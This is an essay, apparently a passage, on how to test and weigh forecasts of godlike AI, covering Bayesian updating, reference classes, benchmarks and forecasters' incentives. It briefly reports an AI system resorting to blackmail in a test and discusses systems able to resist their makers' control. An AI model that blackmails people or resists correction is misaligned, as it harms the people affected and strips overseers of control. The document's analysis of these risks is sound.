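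Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, people sensibly eat the cookies. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know a lot about what colleagues want and countless people have shared food harmlessly, whereas nobody has any experience of AI much more powerful than its makers.

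Barnett and colleagues make a better criticism of the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail in a test and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, no behaviour by present systems could count against it.

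Most of this dispute is about what goals AI will have. Claims about its capabilities are easier to test, because capabilities can appear in stages. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems are powerful enough to resist control in some situations but not others. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. This period would give people time to notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the first attempt to control a system strong enough to defeat its makers must still succeed, and that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on it.

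People who expect catastrophe also answer that a theory can only be tested against a particular rival. Many of them said years ago that very capable AI would arrive within decades. That prediction could have failed, and it set them apart from people who thought AI would stall, but not from people who also expect very capable AI and think it will turn out well. The pessimists and these optimists predict the same events until late on, so if one theory is untestable for now, the other is too.

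This answer is a fair excuse for the lack of a test, but it does not justify being 99 per cent sure which side is right. When two theories have predicted the same things so far, the success of those predictions is no reason to prefer one theory over the other.

A date makes the claim much easier to test. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that godlike AI will arrive in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. If five years pass without it, that person should lower the chance for the remaining five to 33 per cent. If ten years pass without it, the forecast has failed. Someone who says only that godlike AI will arrive eventually never has to lower the estimate by a definite amount. Sceptics who say it will never arrive could be proved wrong by its arrival, but waiting can't prove them right. Their claim is easier to refute than the claim that it will arrive eventually, but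 no more likely to be true for that reason.

### Evidence that both sides expected

Forecasts of godlike AI have moderate critics as well as people who reject them outright. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses "superintelligence perspective" for a set of claims about the next few years: AI will automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim involves both the direction of AI development and its speed or extent.

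Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly, and they don't assume that human minds do anything a machine could not. They expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be weaker and more uneven, and the effects on society to be more gradual. Williams thinks even their best arguments are not decisive and leave the general direction unchallenged. Cal Newport goes much further, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

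An impressive new model is therefore bad news for Newport's position, but responsible sceptics expected it as much as believers did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much difference this makes:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will gain godlike powers, which is odds of 1 to 9. A result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. Three such results raise the odds to 8 to 9, or 47 per cent.

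The 47 per cent is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that one of them doesn't make the others more likely. If a single improvement in training produced record scores in mathematics, coding and physics, for example, anyone who knew the mathematics score would expect the other two. If each of those two is then 95 per cent likely when the claim is true and 90 per cent likely when it is false, together they raise the probability only from 18 to about 20 per cent. Someone who counts the three scores as separate evidence will be far too confident.

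The choice of views to test against the evidence also matters. In the next example, a reader divides their belief among three views of AI and then sees a large advance.

| View | Belief before | Chance the view gave to the advance | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is about to stall | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| AI will keep improving but stay well short of godlike | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| AI will become godlike | 10% | 90% | 15% |

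Believers can truthfully say that the advance made their view 50% more likely, and moderate sceptics that it widened their view's lead. Both are true because the view that AI is about to stall lost nearly all its probability, and most of that went to the moderate sceptics' view.

Williams says the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour believers over many of their critics, and cites the superforecasters who gave AI little chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI's success there counts heavily against anyone who thought it was near its limits, but much less against a responsible sceptic, who might have expected the medal and still doubt that the same system will soon run a country.

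Evidence can help show whether believers or moderates are right only if the two groups predicted different results. Suppose believers give a 60 per cent chance that by 2029 an AI system will have run a profitable company for a year without human help, and moderates give 10 per cent. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the believers are right should raise that to 40 per cent if it happens and lower it to about 5 per cent if it doesn't. The reader would learn more from the answer to a single question like this than from another dozen record scores in mathematics.

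### Choosing past cases to compare with

The starting probability of 10 per cent in these examples was arbitrary, and nobody has a good way to choose that number for godlike AI. Williams's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest change in human history. That is a reason to choose a low starting probability, but it isn't enough to settle on a particular figure.

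Forecasters usually look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts that figure, which anyone could check against the same records, with estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Those estimates can't be based on similar past cases, because there are no records of earlier superintelligences.

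People judge these forecasts by very different comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while Yudkowsky and others compare it to the arrival of humans. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) recalls Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who told the English in 1014 that the world was "nearing the end".

Laplace's simple rule shows how much depends on the choice. If something has happened in s of n past cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The numbers of technologies and prophecies below are only illustrative.

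| AI belongs with | Past cases | Cases with a godlike result | Chance by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of mind far more capable than earlier ones | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Prophecies that the world was about to end | 100 | 0 | 1% |

Calculation cannot settle which row is right, because each class leaves something out. People chose the arrival of humans as a comparison because its outcome was dramatic. Wulfstan had no measurements to extrapolate, and a list of prophecies of the world's end could contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. Electricity cannot design better versions of itself, so it is a better guide to how quickly people will adopt AI than to what AI could do.

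Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no reference class can give a reliable probability for human extinction caused by AI. They accept that every choice of class involves judgment, even for car insurance, though a different choice there might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. They also consider whether theory could replace past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones happen, and physics shows how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory connecting small events to large ones. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

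Forecasts in the 2022 tournament on existential risk varied widely, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. The specialists' median was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent.

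In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, defends the use of such numbers. Hickman argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Changes in a number can also be informative. In mid-December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. It gave 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

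This is a good example of a crowd using evidence well, but invasions are much easier to forecast than godlike AI. There have been many invasions, troops were gathering on the border, and the answer came within weeks. Hickman is right that a stated probability is better than a vague word, but it can still be a poor guide to what will happen, and readers may trust it too much because it looks like the result of a calculation.

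### Testing the forecaster instead

When a forecast can't be checked, checking the forecaster may not help, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. The RAND review says that a person could be well calibrated on next year's test scores but poorly calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI. It also cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

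The problem is worse for very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using a squared-error score.

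Much of that number comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, though that is still hundreds of times more than the 2022 tournament included. So a good record can't show whether someone's estimate of the risk of extinction should be 1 per cent or one in a million. It is more useful for judging forecasts of godlike powers, because people who disagree about those often give probabilities such as 20 and 50 per cent, and many of the intermediate steps are neither rare nor far off. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that success at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones.

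### What tests can miss

Tests of AI soon stop distinguishing between the best models, a problem called benchmark saturation. When researchers introduced the multiple-choice exam MMLU in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, too close together to show which was best. Saturation makes forecasts of godlike AI especially hard to judge, because scores level off near 100 per cent whether the models have stopped improving or have gone far beyond the test.

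A model can also score highly on a test because it saw the answers during training. In one experiment, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 got it right 57 per cent of the time. A rate that high suggests the model may have seen the questions during training, although some missing options are easy to guess.

Models also soon score highly on new tests meant to resist memorisation. François Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 around unfamiliar visual puzzles, yet by February 2026 the best model listed in the RAND review scored about 85 per cent. The review's next chapter still describes leading models as well below expert level on the test. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft under human direction, but people who write about AI without such help make the same kind of mistake, because a statement about what AI can't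 do may be out of date before it is published.

A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers have not found how to bring it out, as happened before researchers discovered step-by-step prompting. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it does not. Developers often test their own models with unusual prompts, and outside testers often get much lower scores for the same model. Sceptics who rely on the outside scores may underestimate the model, and believers who rely on the developer's scores may overestimate what ordinary users will see.

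Believers could always say that a model has the ability and nobody has elicited it yet. This excuse becomes weaker the harder people have tried. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous skill. If a thorough search would find the skill four times out of five when it exists, and the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If a careless search would find it only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 26 per cent. A company that reports that its model lacks an ability should therefore report how much time, money and extra training the testers used to look for it.

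### Who gains from the forecast

People who forecast godlike AI often stand to profit from it. James O'Sullivan, who lectures on literature and digital culture at University College Cork, calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". His *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the story of godlike AI justifies enormous valuations for companies that have not shown they can support themselves. Investors may stop asking about ordinary profits if they believe a firm is building humanity's last invention. The story also makes the firm's leaders look indispensable and draws attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers.

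The science writer Philip Ball agrees that the industry has set the terms of the debate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He objects to journalists treating AI workers as authorities on the future. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts started an international panic, although the warnings were years old.

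O'Sullivan and Ball are right that the story can be useful to the companies, but it also has drawbacks for them. O'Sullivan says it helps them avoid regulation, yet he also describes an American executive order, since revoked, that placed its strongest duties on the makers of the largest models. Telling governments that a product could kill everyone is an unusual way to avoid regulation. If Ball is right that the companies now believe the myth, they are mistaken rather than lying, and showing that the story helps them sell their products would not answer their claims.

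Other people profit from playing down AI's powers. A company that fears strict rules, for example, has a reason to call AI an ordinary product. Barnett and colleagues, who say Yudkowsky and Soares are doing something closer to theology than science, run an AI company that a halt to development could ruin. Their financial interest is publicly known, and it doesn't weaken their argument about falsifiability.

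Having a motive to make a claim can make someone unreliable, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a company would announce that it was close to superintelligence whether or not this was true. The announcement is then equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule it should not change a listener's estimate. Lowering the estimate because the company stands to profit would be as much of a mistake as raising it. Drug companies also profit when people believe in their drugs, yet some of the drugs work, and regulators use trials to find out which ones.

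Statements that harm the speaker are usually better evidence than statements that benefit the speaker. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public is more credible than someone who warns the public while selling shares. But people who already believe in superintelligence are more likely to join AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that colleagues then constantly reinforce the belief. Sincere belief among insiders is therefore weaker evidence than the number of believers suggests.

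Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, concluding that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. The record does not support this for near-term capabilities, because the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament underestimated test scores less than the superforecasters did. He could still be right about AI's effects on society, where knowing how to train a model helps much less.

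Financial interests can distort the measurements as well as the claims. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, but the version it released was substantially different. Both cases make it harder for outsiders to know what the scores mean, though neither proves that a score was false.

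### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast about AI may affect how AI develops. If investors believe that superintelligence is near, they pay for more computers and researchers, which brings more capable systems sooner. A well-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up.

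O'Sullivan thinks forecasts of superintelligence work the same way. Money and young researchers go to the companies that promise it, other kinds of AI research get less of both, and the future comes to resemble the prediction. This would explain part of the recent progress, though the progress is still real. Investment can bring superintelligence forward by years only if it is possible to build.

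A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. If a forecast of disaster leads governments to restrict AI and no disaster follows, the outcome will fit both the critics' claim that the forecast was wrong and the supporters' claim that it worked. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that people who estimate the danger from AI often don't state what response to it they are assuming. For an asteroid, one can calculate the risk if nobody acts. But AI exists only because people build it, and its builders try to make it controllable as part of making it useful, so it is unclear what "if nobody acts" would mean for AI.

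### Making the forecasts easier to judge

Forecasts are easier to judge when forecasters name dated milestones that would count against them if missed. The RAND review suggests two signs that AI is moving faster than cautious planners assume: systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and systems that do more than half of AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of its own AI research done by AI at 26 per cent, although it and RAND may define automation somewhat differently. Milestones for godlike powers should also lie outside mathematics and coding, because both believers and responsible sceptics already expect great success there.

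A milestone is most useful if both sides publish their probabilities for it before anyone knows the result, in a place where nobody can alter them. RAND recommends regular tournaments on questions that can be settled in 6 to 24 months, with a permanent record of each person's accuracy. These would show whose view of AI has predicted events well so far, though not who is right about 2040. Hickman argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of progress deserve less trust when they call it hype.

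Conditional questions ask how likely something is if something else happens first. They partly address the problem of forecasts that change the future, because one can ask separately about a world with strict regulation and a world without it. They also reveal inconsistent beliefs. Hickman imagines a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but finding it is useful because the person then has to decide which of the three numbers to change.

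Companies keep some of the most important evidence private, including what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Asking employees how much AI speeds up their work is not enough. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may be just as bad at judging how much they help. RAND proposes that companies record in a standard form how many experiments AI systems run and how much code they write, so that regulators or trusted testers could compare firms without publishing their secrets. It also proposes that independent organisations keep some test questions private and replace others every month, which would make it harder for companies to train on the answers.

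None of this will produce a precise probability soon, but many decisions don't need one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2 per cent, so someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent should both want it. If it costs $20 billion, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and only the second person should want it. Debating exact probabilities therefore helps most with decisions about expensive measures, such as halting AI development, and hardly at all with cheap ones, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

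This reasoning breaks down if people treat human extinction as an infinite loss, because then even the tiniest probability justifies any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that mistake to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. They recommend that governments choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which is a fair demand and rules out simply waiting. Williams reaches a similar position as a sceptic. He finds no argument against the superintelligence perspective decisive, so he thinks the possibility that it is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

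Preparing too early also has drawbacks. RAND warns that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. It therefore suggests different triggers for different policies. Security agencies should act when a model shows a dangerous ability, since a model that can help to design a pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before they pay for large retraining schemes, but they need years to pass the laws and set up the offices to run them. If the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations will not be ready in time.
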